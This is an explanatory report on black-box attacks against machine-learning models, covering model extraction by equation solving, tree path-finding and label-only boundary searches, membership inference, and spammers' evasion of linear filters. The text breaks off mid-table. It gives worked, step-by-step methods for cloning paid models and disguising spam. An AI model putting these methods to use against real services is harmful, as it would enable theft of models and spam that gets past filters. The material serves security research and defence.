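# Model extraction and membership inference through black-box queries: spam filters, stock predictors and the defences

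## What can someone learn about a model only by querying it?

Model extraction and membership inference are attacks on machine-learning models that require only the ability to send inputs to a model and read its answers. In model extraction, the attacker collects enough answers to build a working copy of the model. In membership inference, the attacker uses the answers to judge whether a particular record, such as a patient's file or a private email, was in the model's training data. Both attacks work through the same interface that paying customers use, so the attacker doesn't have to break into a server. For that reason, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attacks of this kind as the most practical in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

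Spam filters were an early target. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how a spammer could probe a filter with test messages until a suitable one got through. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's commercial prediction services, then rebuilt them from the services' answers to queries. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016; published at a security conference in 2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested whether a given record was in a model's training data. NIST credits an earlier form of membership testing to Homer and colleagues, who used statistics computed from genomic data.

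### What a model is and what it returns

A predictive model is a function that takes an input x, usually a list of numbers, and returns an output f(x). The entries in the list are called features. For an email, they might record which words it contains, and for a share, last week's return and yesterday's trading volume. A training algorithm builds the function from training data, a collection of example inputs that are each paired with a correct answer, or label. The algorithm sets the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how an input turns into an output. A record is a member if it was in the training data and a non-member otherwise.

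Lowd and Meek studied a simple kind of spam filter. Each feature is a word or other token that a message either contains or lacks, and each has a weight, positive if it is typical of junk and negative if it is typical of wanted mail. The filter adds up the weights of the features present and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold T, or in symbols, if w·x > T. Suppose "prize" weighs 3, "click" weighs 2, "meeting" weighs −4, and the threshold is 4. A message with the first two words scores 5, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 1, and the message passes. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to the other. Real filters of this type work the same way but have many more features. Lowd and Meek trained theirs on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had sorted by hand, which yielded almost 290,000 features.

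A spam filter may return only a label, "spam" or "not spam", or it may also return a confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to its answer. One blocked message might come back with 0.97 and another with 0.53. The score is much more useful to an attacker than the label alone, because it gives some idea of how far a message lies from the boundary between spam and not spam, while the label shows only which side the message is on.

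A price model performs regression, which means it returns a number, whereas the filter returns a class. Its input describes a share on a given day, and its output is a forecast return, such as +0.4% over the next day. In most such models, a small change in the inputs shifts the forecast a little, so the output is already as informative as a confidence score. If the service publishes only "buy" or "sell", customers see only the sign of the forecast, and the price model becomes a two-class classifier like the filter. Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking when an adversary could reverse engineer a regression function, with car insurance rates as their example.

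### The view from outside

The target model is the deployed model that the attacker can query but not inspect. With black-box access, the attacker sends inputs and reads outputs but cannot see the parameters, the code or the training data. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, and many realistic cases fall somewhere between the two. Access may also be indirect. Shokri and colleagues describe an app whose developer forwards users' inputs to a model in the cloud. An attacker who types into the app is querying the model, whether or not the app displays the model's raw output.

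*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists the forms a model's answer can take, from least to most detailed. With label-only access, the attacker learns only the most likely class. The other forms are the label with its score, the scores of the few most likely classes, the scores of all classes, and the logits, which are the raw numbers a neural network computes before it converts them into probabilities. Other things being equal, more detail should make an attack more effective.

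Even with unlimited queries, an attacker generally cannot learn a model's exact weights. Doubling every weight and the threshold in the toy filter above leaves every verdict unchanged, so no number of verdicts could distinguish the two filters. Confidence scores might, since the doubled filter would usually compute more extreme ones. Neural networks have the same kind of ambiguity, and there even scores do not remove it. As Jagielski and colleagues point out, one can scale up the weights going into a neuron and scale down the weights coming out of it by the same factor, or reorder the neurons, without changing the outputs. Queries can distinguish between two possible sets of internals only if they would produce different outputs, so the most an attacker can hope for in general is a functionally equivalent copy, one that returns the target's output on every possible input.

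### Copying, membership and inversion

Copying the model is the attacker's broadest possible goal. The attacker sends inputs, records the answers, and uses the pairs to solve for the target's parameters or to train a new model. Some authors call the copy a surrogate or substitute model.

Membership inference has a much narrower goal. The attacker already holds a complete record and wants to know only whether it was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues explain this narrow focus with the example of a model that has learned a strong link between people's visible traits and their genetic risk of some disease. Anyone can then use the link to guess the risk of a stranger who never gave data to the model's builder. The builder cannot prevent that without making the model useless, because any model that works also works on people outside its training data. Shokri and colleagues therefore ask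 what the model reveals about people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everybody. The term "membership queries" in Lowd and Meek's older paper has nothing to do with training data. It comes from learning theory and means asking whether an input belongs to a class, such as whether a message is spam.

Model inversion tries to recover typical inputs. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used a model's confidence scores to infer sensitive information about the people it describes. The output may represent a whole class, such as one person's face in a face-recognition system, but it is not an actual training record and does not show whether a given record was in the training data.

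### Fidelity and accuracy

A copy of a model can be judged by its accuracy or its fidelity. Accuracy is how often the copy's answer matches the truth, and fidelity is how often it matches the target's answer, right or wrong. If f is the target, g the copy and y the true label of an input x, then accuracy is the probability that g(x) = y and fidelity is the probability that g(x) = f(x). The two can differ, as an example with five invented emails shows.

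| Email | Truth | Target | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery win | spam | spam | spam | spam |
| Forged invoice | spam | not spam | not spam | spam |
| Newsletter the reader ordered | not spam | spam | spam | not spam |
| Note from a colleague | not spam | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| Miracle pills | spam | spam | spam | spam |

Copy A repeats the target's two mistakes, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 60%. Copy B makes no mistakes, so its accuracy is 100%, but its fidelity is only 60% because it disagrees with the target where the target is wrong. B is the better spam filter, but A is more useful to a spammer who wants to know what the target will let through. The most valuable item on the list to the spammer is the forged invoice that gets past the target, and only A predicts that it will.

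Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. If the target and the copy each misclassify 1 email in 100, they disagree on at most 2 in 100, so the distinction between matching the target's accuracy and matching its answers hardly matters for ordinary mail. It matters a great deal for price models, which are wrong much more often. If the target and the copy each correctly predict whether a share will rise or fall on 53 days in 100, and their errors are unrelated, they agree on only about half of the days, so equal accuracy would be very poor evidence of copying.

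Fidelity also depends on which inputs one counts. Tramèr and colleagues measure disagreement both on data that resemble the training examples and on inputs drawn uniformly at random from everything the model accepts. For a spam filter, the first would be real mail and the second random combinations of words. A copy may agree with the filter on real mail but often disagree on random text, and whether this is a failure depends on the attacker's purpose. An attacker who plans to disguise messages needs the copy to agree with the filter on doctored messages, which may not resemble real mail. For numerical outputs, one must also decide what counts as "the same". Forecasts of +0.41% and +0.40% match for most purposes, but +0.1% and −0.1% probably don't.

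### What the attacker knows and controls

Knowing the model's type makes it easier to copy. An attacker who knows that the target is a weighted sum only needs to find the weights. Otherwise, the attacker must first guess the form or train a flexible model that might approximate it. Providers vary in how much they disclose. Among the services that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2016, BigML published the range, mean and standard deviation of each feature in the training data, while Google did not even specify the training algorithm. Such secrecy offers limited protection because the attacker may not need to know the algorithm. Shokri and colleagues assume an attacker who may know nothing about it but can open an account on the same platform and use it to train other models in the same way.

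An attacker may also need to know which features the model uses. NIST singles out cybersecurity, finance and healthcare as fields where this knowledge is important, because software there converts raw data into features before applying the model. The words a spam filter uses as features are easy to guess. Lowd and Meek allowed their simulated spammer at most 23,000 words from an English dictionary, out of the filter's almost 290,000 features. The inputs of a price model are harder to guess, since a forecast does not show whether it came from past prices, company accounts, news reports or some mixture.

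Tramèr and colleagues distinguish between direct and indirect queries. In a direct query, the attacker supplies the feature list x and gets back the model's output, f(x). In an indirect query, such as an email sent to a spam filter, the attacker supplies a raw object M. The service extracts the features using a function ex, which the attacker may not know, and returns f(ex(M)). Extraction usually discards information, so different objects can produce the same input to the model. For example, a filter that only counts words cannot distinguish a message from the same message with its sentences in reverse order. The attacker can still experiment, but each answer depends on both the extraction step and the model.

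What an attacker can learn also depends on how freely they can choose inputs. A spammer can write any message and mail it to a test account behind the filter. If a price service accepts a list of numbers from the client, an attacker can likewise describe a share that no exchange has ever listed, such as one with zero volume and a 900% gain. Some services also accept inputs with features left blank, which Tramèr and colleagues found could drastically improve some of their attacks. But if a price service accepts only a ticker symbol and looks up the rest, the attacker can choose only which shares to ask about and when. Lowd and Meek also left open the question of what an adversary can learn by passive observation.

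Finally, the query budget is the number of queries that an attacker can afford or that the service allows. Almost every extraction result is about how much fidelity or accuracy an attacker can achieve with a given budget.

### Motives

Jagielski and colleagues divide people who copy models into thieves, who want the model itself, and attackers on reconnaissance, who want to use it to attack something else.

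The spammer belongs with the second group and may not need a full copy. The spammer wants a message that still sells the product and gets past the filter. Lowd and Meek assign a penalty to each change from the ideal sales pitch, with a larger penalty for deleting the product's name than for deleting most other words. The spammer then looks for the version with the lowest total penalty that the filter passes. A good copy still helps, because the spammer can test thousands of disguises on it without sending suspicious messages to the real filter.

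Private data are another reason to attack. Shokri and colleagues describe a model that clinicians trained on patients with a certain disease, perhaps to set the dose of a drug. Anyone who learns that a person's clinical record was in the training data learns that the person has the disease. The harm from revealing membership depends on the data. The Hotmail users whose sorted messages trained a spam filter might well mind if a stranger could confirm that a particular message had been in their inbox. For a stock-price model trained on public price histories, membership would reveal little more than which shares and years its builder had used.

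The obvious motive for copying the price model is money, since a rival with a faithful copy could trade on its forecasts without paying for a subscription. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) states, citing two earlier works, that attackers have already reconstructed financial prediction and risk models through systematic queries. That claim is about whether copying is feasible, and a copy would be valuable only if the original model's forecasts were.

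The simplest reason to copy a model is to avoid paying for queries. Model owners on some platforms charge other users by the query. In 2016, according to Tramèr and colleagues, Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, while BigML's charges ran from $0.10 to $5. The provider may also have trained the model at a low price, expecting to recover the cost from later queries. At Google's minimum, a customer who needs a million predictions pays $500. If 10,000 queries are enough to build a copy, the customer pays $5 for those queries and nothing for later predictions.

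## How can a simple model's parameters be recovered exactly?

Copying some models takes little more than school algebra. If the attacker knows the formula a model uses but not the numbers in it, each answer gives an equation with those numbers as unknowns, and with enough equations the attacker can solve for them. Tramèr and colleagues call this equation solving. It suits models whose output varies smoothly with the input. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so they devised a second method for trees, called path-finding.

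### Linear models

A linear model returns f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the features, like the one in the toy spam filter, plus a constant called the intercept. With d features, it has d + 1 unknowns, namely d weights and the intercept. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 independent queries are enough to find them all.

Take an invented model that forecasts a share's return, in per cent, from three features. The attacker sends four queries.

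| Input | Forecast | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.10 | intercept = 0.10 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.35 | first weight = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −0.10 | second weight = −0.10 − 0.10 = −0.20 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.15 | third weight = 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 |

The copy is therefore f(x) = 0.10 + 0.25x₁ − 0.20x₂ + 0.05x₃. The attacker can test it with a fifth query, (2, 1, 1), for which the copy predicts 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.45. If the target also returns 0.45, the result supports the assumption that the model is linear. A different answer, such as 0.60, would mean that the formula is wrong, perhaps because the target multiplies two of its features together. One match doesn't prove that the copy is right everywhere, because a model might be linear for moderate inputs but cap its forecasts for extreme ones, so a careful attacker would check several points far apart.

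The zeros and ones keep the arithmetic easy, but almost any four inputs would work. They only have to be independent, meaning that the attacker couldn't work out one answer from the others. Sending (2, 0, 0) as the third query would waste it, because the first two answers already imply a forecast of 0.60. Random inputs are independent with high probability. The attacker can also send all the queries in a single batch, because none of them depends on an earlier answer.

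### From probabilities to linear equations

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum, t = w·x + β, where β is the intercept, and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Because the sigmoid always rises with t, an attacker can invert it to recover t = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each probability then gives a linear equation in w and β, and the method above applies unchanged.

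The toy spam filter from the previous section gave "prize" a weight of 3 and had a threshold of 4. As a logistic model, it would have an intercept of −4. An empty message would get a spam probability of 0.018, and a message containing only "prize" would get 0.269. Inverting the sigmoid gives −4 and −1, and the difference of 3 is the weight of "prize". The filter would label both messages "not spam", so an attacker who saw only these labels could not work out the weight. Doubling every weight and the threshold would leave every label unchanged but lower the empty message's score to about 0.0003.

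Tramèr and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of their two-class data sets and recovered every one with d + 1 queries, which came to 41 on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same labels as the targets on all held-out data and random inputs, and their probabilities differed from the targets' by less than a billionth. At Google's minimum price in 2016, each copy would have cost less than ten cents.

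The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data. One of these models was trained on data from 48,842 people, but extracting it took only 109 queries because it had 108 features. A logistic filter with as many features as Lowd and Meek's would need almost 290,000 queries. At the same price, those would cost about $145, which is still cheap compared with collecting labelled mail if that took the owner years.

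### Several classes and small neural networks

A softmax model extends logistic regression to more than two classes. It computes a weighted sum tᵢ for each class i and returns the probabilities pᵢ = e^(tᵢ) / (e^(t₁) + … + e^(t_c)), where c is the number of classes. The c(d + 1) unknowns appear inside exponentials and fractions, so the equations are no longer linear. Exact probabilities allow a shortcut, because the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is linear in x. Tramèr and colleagues used a more general method that also works on neural networks.

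The attacker uses optimisation, starting with a guess at the parameters, computing the probabilities that the guess implies for the queried inputs, and measuring how far they are from the target's answers. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the mismatch stops shrinking. People ordinarily train such models the same way, but with true labels instead of the target's probabilities. For softmax models, adding a small penalty on large weights ensures that there is only one minimum, so the search cannot get stuck at a worse solution.

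On a five-class model built from census data, with 530 unknowns, 265 queries produced a softmax copy that agreed with the target on 99.96% of test data. With 530 queries the agreement was 100%. Although 265 is fewer than the number of unknowns, each answer contains five probabilities, four of them independent because the five must sum to 1, so 265 answers give 1,060 equations. Across all the multiclass data sets tested, one query per unknown was enough for a perfect match, with 260 queries on average and 650 at most. Even a perfect softmax copy may have different weights from the target, because adding the same amount to every class's weighted sum doesn't change the probabilities.

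Neural networks are harder to recover because the mismatch can have many low points, and the search may settle at one that doesn't reproduce the target. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a small network with 2,225 parameters, trained on the same census data. It passes 105 features through a hidden layer of 20 units and then a softmax layer.

| Queries | Fidelity on test data | Fidelity on random inputs |
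|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

For networks, the number of equations is a poor predictor of how many queries are needed. Counted as before, 1,112 queries supply about twice as many equations as unknowns, but the copy still disagrees with the target on more than 5% of random inputs. More queries improve the copy, and none of the four runs took more than 200 seconds on an ordinary laptop. Across all the multiclass data sets, networks of this kind needed an average of 5,410 queries for more than 99.9% fidelity, and ten times as many for agreement on every tested input.

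A copy can also save queries in a later attack. Tramèr and colleagues sent 41,216 queries to a face-recognition model with 412,160 parameters and obtained a copy whose probabilities were within roughly 0.001 of the target's. They ran model inversion on the copy and recovered recognisable faces of all 40 people in the training data. Inverting the target directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. One less common type of model stores some of its training examples as parameters, so solving the equations exposes those examples too.

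### Finding the paths through a decision tree

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, each on one feature, until it reaches an end point called a leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same output, so a small change to a feature usually doesn't change the output, and an attacker has no equation in the features to solve. But if each leaf has a different output, the output identifies the leaf, and path-finding relies on this. In a classification tree, the label and its confidence score together identify the leaf, and in a regression tree the forecast alone may be enough.

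Suppose that a tree forecasts a share's return from its trading volume, on a scale from 0 to 100, and last week's return, from −10% to +10%. It has three leaves:

- volume of 40 or less: forecast +0.12
- volume above 40, last week's return of −2% or less: forecast +0.31
- volume above 40, last week's return above −2%: forecast −0.08

The attacker knows none of this and starts at a random point, say volume 50 and return 0, where the forecast is −0.08. Keeping the return at 0, the attacker tries both ends of the volume scale. At 100 the forecast is still −0.08, but at 0 it is +0.12, so the tree must have a split between 0 and 50. A binary search finds it by repeatedly halving the gap. Volume 25 gives +0.12, 37.5 gives +0.12, 43.75 gives −0.08, and further queries close in on 40. The attacker then sets the volume back to 50 and varies the return in the same way. At −10% the forecast is +0.31,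 and another binary search finds the split at −2%.

The first leaf is now mapped, and the search has found two outputs from unexplored leaves. The attacker repeats the procedure from a point inside each of these leaves. For example, the attacker starts from volume 20 and return 0, moves the return to either extreme and still gets +0.12, so that leaf has no condition on last week's return. The attack ends when no unexplored leaf remains. For categorical features, such as a share's industry, the attacker tries each value in turn.

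A binary search takes about log₂(b/ε) queries to locate a threshold to within ε on a scale of width b. A precision of 0.001 on the volume scale takes 17 queries. The attacker has to test every feature at every leaf, including the many that have no effect there, and may find the same threshold from several leaves. For a tree with m leaves and d numerical features, the worst-case number of queries grows in proportion to m² × d × log₂(b/ε).

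Incomplete queries, which leave some features blank, avoid much of this work. When BigML's service reached a test on a blank feature, it stopped and returned the value stored at that point in the tree. The response also listed the features involved, including the one the tree was about to test. An attacker can send an entirely blank input to learn which feature the tree tests first, find where the tree splits on it, and then work down one layer at a time without trying irrelevant features.

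### Spam and Bitcoin trees

Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions in simulation on eight trees that BigML's users had published in its gallery. They first checked what information the live service returned, then downloaded the trees and queried them on their own machine, discarding anything the service would have withheld. As in this report's running examples, one tree classifies email as spam from the words in it, and another predicts the Bitcoin price from daily opening and closing values.

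| | Email spam | Bitcoin price |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 219 | 155 |
| Distinct leaf outputs | 78 | 155 |
| Queries, complete inputs only | 42,324 | 31,956 |
| Test fidelity, complete inputs only | 87.20% | 100% |
| Queries, with incomplete inputs | 21,808 | 7,390 |
| Test fidelity, with incomplete inputs | 99.70% | 100% |

The spam tree is harder because its leaves share outputs. If the low-volume leaf in the invented tree also output −0.08, an attacker starting from volume 50 and return 0 would see −0.08 at both ends of the volume scale and conclude that volume didn't matter. A spam tree has only two labels, so its leaves differ mainly in their confidence scores, and the 219 leaves had just 78 distinct combinations of label and score. A regression tree puts a real number in each leaf, usually an average of the training examples there, and these numbers rarely match. All 155 leaves of the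 Bitcoin tree had different outputs.

The copy of the spam tree made without incomplete queries matched the target on 100% of random inputs but on 87.20% of real test messages, which is the figure that matters to a spammer. Random inputs probably almost all fall into a few large regions of the tree, while real messages more often fall into small ones that the search missed.

A theoretical result points to the same cause. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (Black, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) studies how many of n given points, each with d features, a learner must query to work out a tree's labels for all of them. If every leaf has its own label and the number of leaves is small and fixed, the learner needs on the order of d + log n queries. If the leaves share only two labels, it may need on the order of n, because a tiny "spam" leaf can sit inside a large "not spam"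 region and only a query that lands in that leaf will reveal it. The general bound for distinct labels grows exponentially with the number of leaves, so it can't be used to estimate the number of queries needed for a tree the size of the Bitcoin one.

Distinct outputs do not guarantee a quick attack either. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) ran the published path-finding code on ten new trees, using only predictions, without confidence scores or incomplete queries. Their best copy of the 207-leaf spam tree reached 82% fidelity. They recovered a 158-leaf regression tree perfectly with 28,088 queries. On another regression tree, with 235 leaves and 144 features, the attack generated so many queries that it exceeded the experiment's one-hour limit, and the best copy made in that hour matched only 3% of outputs. They recovered all ten trees with their own method, but it requires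 control of the computer that runs the model, which goes well beyond black-box access.

### Tests on live services

Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on Amazon's and BigML's live services, against models in their own accounts. They used only the public interfaces and bypassed no access controls. They told the affected companies about the results in February 2016.

In a test on BigML, a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves was set up as a black-box model and queried from a second account. Path-finding recovered an exact description of the tree in 1,722 queries, or 1,150 with incomplete inputs. The shorter attack took 631 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the service to respond. The price would depend on the owner's fee, but at BigML's own rates, 1,150 queries would cost between about 12 cents and $5.75. A second tree, which predicted how people like their steak, took 4,013 queries and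 about 35 minutes.

Amazon's service used logistic regression and charged $0.0001 per prediction. All four copies matched their targets on every tested input.

| Target on Amazon | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circles (synthetic, 2 features) | 278 | $0.03 |
| Iris flowers | 644 | $0.07 |
| Handwritten digits | 650 | $0.07 |
| Adult (census data) | 1,485 | $0.15 |

Hidden processing increased the number of queries needed to extract the first target. A plain logistic regression on two features would take three queries, but by default Amazon sorted each numerical feature into bins and gave each bin its own weight, without publishing the bin edges. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges with binary searches for the points at which the output jumped, and those searches account for most of the 278 queries. Once they knew the bins, they could reproduce the processing and solve the equations as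 usual. Incomplete inputs helped here too, because Amazon treated a missing feature as zero, which made it easy to isolate one weight at a time.

### What the attacker must know and control

Equation solving requires the right formula. With the wrong one, the equations may have no solution, or one that fits the queried points but fails elsewhere. An attacker can fit a flexible model instead, but this is inefficient. Tramèr and colleagues treated the type of the 530-parameter softmax model as unknown and fitted a neural network with 111,005 parameters. Using ten times as many queries as before, they obtained a copy with 99.5% fidelity but much less accurate probabilities.

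An attacker who is unsure of the model's type can still try several candidates and keep the one that best predicts a set of answers held back for testing. The attacker can reuse the same answers for every candidate, so trying more candidates takes computing time but few or no extra queries. The attack on Amazon used this method because the documentation left out several details of how the service built its models.

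The method also needs precise outputs. If a service rounds the toy filter's score for an empty message from 0.018 to 0.02, the recovered intercept is about −3.89 instead of −4, and such errors spread to the weights. If the service returns only labels, the attacker has no equations to solve and almost no way to tell one leaf of a decision tree from another. The attacker then has to search for the decision boundary, which took about 50 times as many queries for linear models.

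An attacker who cannot choose inputs can still solve a linear model from other people's queries, provided the attacker sees both inputs and answers and the inputs vary enough. If features move together, the attacker may be unable to separate their weights. Suppose that the invented return forecaster accepts only real shares, and that their second and third features are always equal. The attacker can then learn that the two weights sum to −0.15, but not that they are −0.20 and 0.05. The copy will still forecast correctly as long as the two features stay equal. For a tree, an attacker who cannot choose inputs cannot run a binary search, and can only tell that a threshold lies between two observed values.

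An attacker who can send only a ticker symbol must first guess which features the model uses and get the same data elsewhere, because they can't write the equations without the feature values.

### Forests and boosted trees

Many models in use combine a large number of trees. A random forest averages the trees' outputs or takes a vote among them. A boosted model adds up the outputs of trees trained one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack such models and suspected that they would be more resistant, because an answer that combines the outputs of a hundred trees doesn't identify a leaf in any of them. There has been little research since then. *BarkBeetle* (2025) counts only a few works on extracting even single decision trees, and its own attack induces hardware faults while the model runs.

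Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, extracted random forests exactly, using a much more permissive interface. Some services explain a decision by giving a counterfactual, a similar input that would have received a different answer. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the same application with a slightly higher income would have succeeded. The attack requires the closest such input, and the attacker must be able to restrict the search to any region they choose.

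The attacker queries the centre of the input space and asks for the nearest counterfactual. If the nearest counterfactual to (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.4), the model splits on the second feature at 0.4. The attacker divides the space along that line and repeats the procedure in each part. When a region contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label, and the attacker can stop dividing it. The attacker doesn't need to separate the individual trees, because any forest is equivalent to one larger tree that divides the space into boxes.

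On a data set about criminal reoffending, Khouna and colleagues recovered forests of 5 to 100 trees using between 74 and 148 queries on average, and the copies provably gave the same labels as the targets. The forests of 100 trees had almost 7,000 nodes on average but took only about 130 queries to recover. This was a favourable case because the data had just five features, three of them yes-or-no and the other two restricted to discrete values, so there were few distinct regions to map. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the number of splits on each feature, so ten features with ten splits each could require on the order of ten billion queries.

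The theory in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* also covers boosted trees, since they too divide the input space into boxes, but the experiments include only single trees and random forests. The paper deals only with models that output a class, and neither its proof nor its experiments cover a boosted model that outputs a numerical return forecast without counterfactuals.

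## How can a spam filter be copied from its verdicts alone?

Even if a filter returns only "spam" or "not spam", with no score to put into an equation, an attacker can find its decision boundary. The attacker changes a message a little at a time until the verdict changes, and the boundary lies between the last two versions. For a linear filter, a few points on the boundary are enough to work out the rest of it.

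### Finding the boundary with a line search

Take an invented filter with three features: how often "free", "winner" and "meeting" appear per 100 words. It blocks a message when

2 × free + 1.5 × winner − 1 × meeting > 3.

The attacker knows the features and that the filter is linear, but not its weights or threshold. A message with none of the three words passes, and a message with "free" at 10 does not. The attacker runs a binary search between them, like the one for thresholds in a decision tree. The filter blocks the message with "free" at 5 and at 2.5, passes it at 1.25, and blocks it again at 1.875. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it from 10 to roughly 0.01. The search converges on 1.5, the boundary for "free". Researchers call this a line search because all the messages tested lie on one line through the input space. A second line search, on "winner", finds the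 boundary at 2.

Adding "meeting" to a message that already passes never changes the verdict, because the word's weight is negative. The attacker therefore starts with a blocked message, holding "free" at 2, which is enough to block it, and raises "meeting" until the message passes, at 1.

The weighted sum equals the threshold at each of these points. The attacker can't determine the scale of the weights from the verdicts, so they can set the threshold to 1 and solve for the weights.

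| Point on the boundary | Equation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| free = 1.5 | 1.5 × (weight of "free") = 1 | 2/3 |
| winner = 2 | 2 × (weight of "winner") = 1 | 1/2 |
| free = 2, meeting = 1 | 2 × 2/3 + (weight of "meeting") = 1 | −1/3 |

The copy is the original filter divided by 3, so it gives the same verdict on every message. In practice, each search stops at a small interval rather than an exact value, so the copy may be wrong about messages very close to the boundary.

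The three searches take about 30 queries, whereas four exact scores would have been enough. A verdict has only two possible values, so one query can at best rule out half of the remaining interval.

Lowd and Meek gave a general version of this attack that starts from any blocked message and any message that passes. The attacker changes the features of the blocked message one at a time to match the passing message, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. The attacker adjusts that feature until the message only just passes, moves it one unit further into the passing region, and then measures how far each of the other features must move before the filter blocks the message. A feature that must move twice as far as another has half the weight. Lowd and Meek proved that the attack finds every weight to within any chosen percentage, using a number of queries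 that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

### How many queries a copy takes

Tramèr and colleagues ran Lowd and Meek's attack on their two-class logistic regressions, using only the labels. It needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, or roughly 50 for each parameter. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the average attack would have cost about a dollar.

They also tried adaptive retraining. The attacker queries some random inputs and trains a rough copy on the answers. The attacker then queries inputs near the copy's decision boundary, where its classifications are least certain, and retrains it with the new answers included. This avoids querying inputs that the copy already classifies correctly. With 827 queries on average, the copies matched their targets on more than 99% of tested inputs. Lowd and Meek's attack was more efficient only when the attacker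 could make enough queries for a line search on every feature.

Adaptive retraining also works in settings where Lowd and Meek's attack doesn't. With indirect queries, the service extracts the features, so the attacker may be unable to change one feature smoothly while holding the others fixed. Tramèr and colleagues found that this limitation made no major difference to adaptive retraining on their linear models. Adaptive retraining also copied classifiers with curved boundaries, reaching over 99% agreement after 2,050 queries on average.

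Lowd and Meek's attack works only on filters with two classes, so it wouldn't work on one that sorts mail into an inbox, a promotions folder and a junk folder. For linear models with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues used 100 queries per parameter and made copies that agreed with the originals more than 99.9% of the time. This took 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 at most, about 100 times as many as with confidence scores. They did not try to copy decision trees, such as BigML's spam tree, from labels alone.

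The two-class models in these tests had at most 112 features. At 50 queries per feature, copying a filter with 290,000 features, like Lowd and Meek's, would take about 14.5 million test emails. A spammer would need a strong reason to send that many, and usually wants less than a full copy.

### The cheapest message that gets through

Lowd and Meek named the spammer's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one that passes, and can ask for the verdict on any other. The aim is to find the passing message with the lowest total penalty, or cost, which for a message x is

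a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁*| + a₂|x₂ − x₂*| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙ*|,

where x* is the ideal sales pitch and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter passes. An attack succeeds fully if it always finds a message with that cost using polynomially many queries. If it always finds one that costs at most k times the minimum, it succeeds to within a factor of k.

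The difficulty depends on the filter and on how much more useful some messages are to the spammer than others. If all messages were equally useful, the spammer could send the one already known to pass and would need no queries.

When features can take any value, a spammer can get past a linear filter at the lowest cost by changing just one feature. Suppose that the spammer's ideal message for the invented filter has "free" at 3 and neither of the other words, so it scores 6 and has to lose 3 points. Removing one unit of "free" costs the spammer 3, because the offer is the point of the message, while adding one unit of "meeting" costs 1. The spammer could lose the 3 points by cutting "free" by 1.5, at a cost of 4.5, or by adding 3 units of "meeting", at a cost of 3. No mixture of the two costs less than 3. The spammer therefore needs to find the feature that lowers the score most per unit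 of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that their attack can get as close to the minimum cost as the spammer likes.

The features in their spam filters, however, were Boolean, either present or absent, so the attacker can't move one gradually towards the boundary. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large filter. A word with a tiny weight matters only if the weights of the other words in the message add up to almost exactly the threshold. Finding such a message means finding weights with a particular total, a standard hard problem called subset sum.

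The spammer can ignore words that are almost useless as a disguise. Lowd and Meek's algorithm for Boolean features starts from a legitimate message and treats it as the ideal spam with a long list of changes. It tries undoing each change or replacing two changes with a single new one, and keeps the result if the message still passes the filter. Each successful step shortens the list by one, and the algorithm stops when no step works.

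If every change counts equally, the final list is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one. A disguise with fewer than half as many changes would have to include a change that does more than the two weakest changes on the list combined, and the algorithm would already have swapped it in for those two. This guarantee does not extend to arbitrary rules. If a filter passed only two messages and the spammer knew the one that required more changes, the spammer could find the other only by luck or exhaustive search.

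Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on two filters trained on the Hotmail data. The first, a naive Bayes filter, sets each word's weight by comparing how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The second, a maximum-entropy filter, is a logistic regression. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of filter and word list, counting each added or obscured word as one change.

| Words available to the spammer | Filter | Median changes | Median queries | Most queries |
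|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
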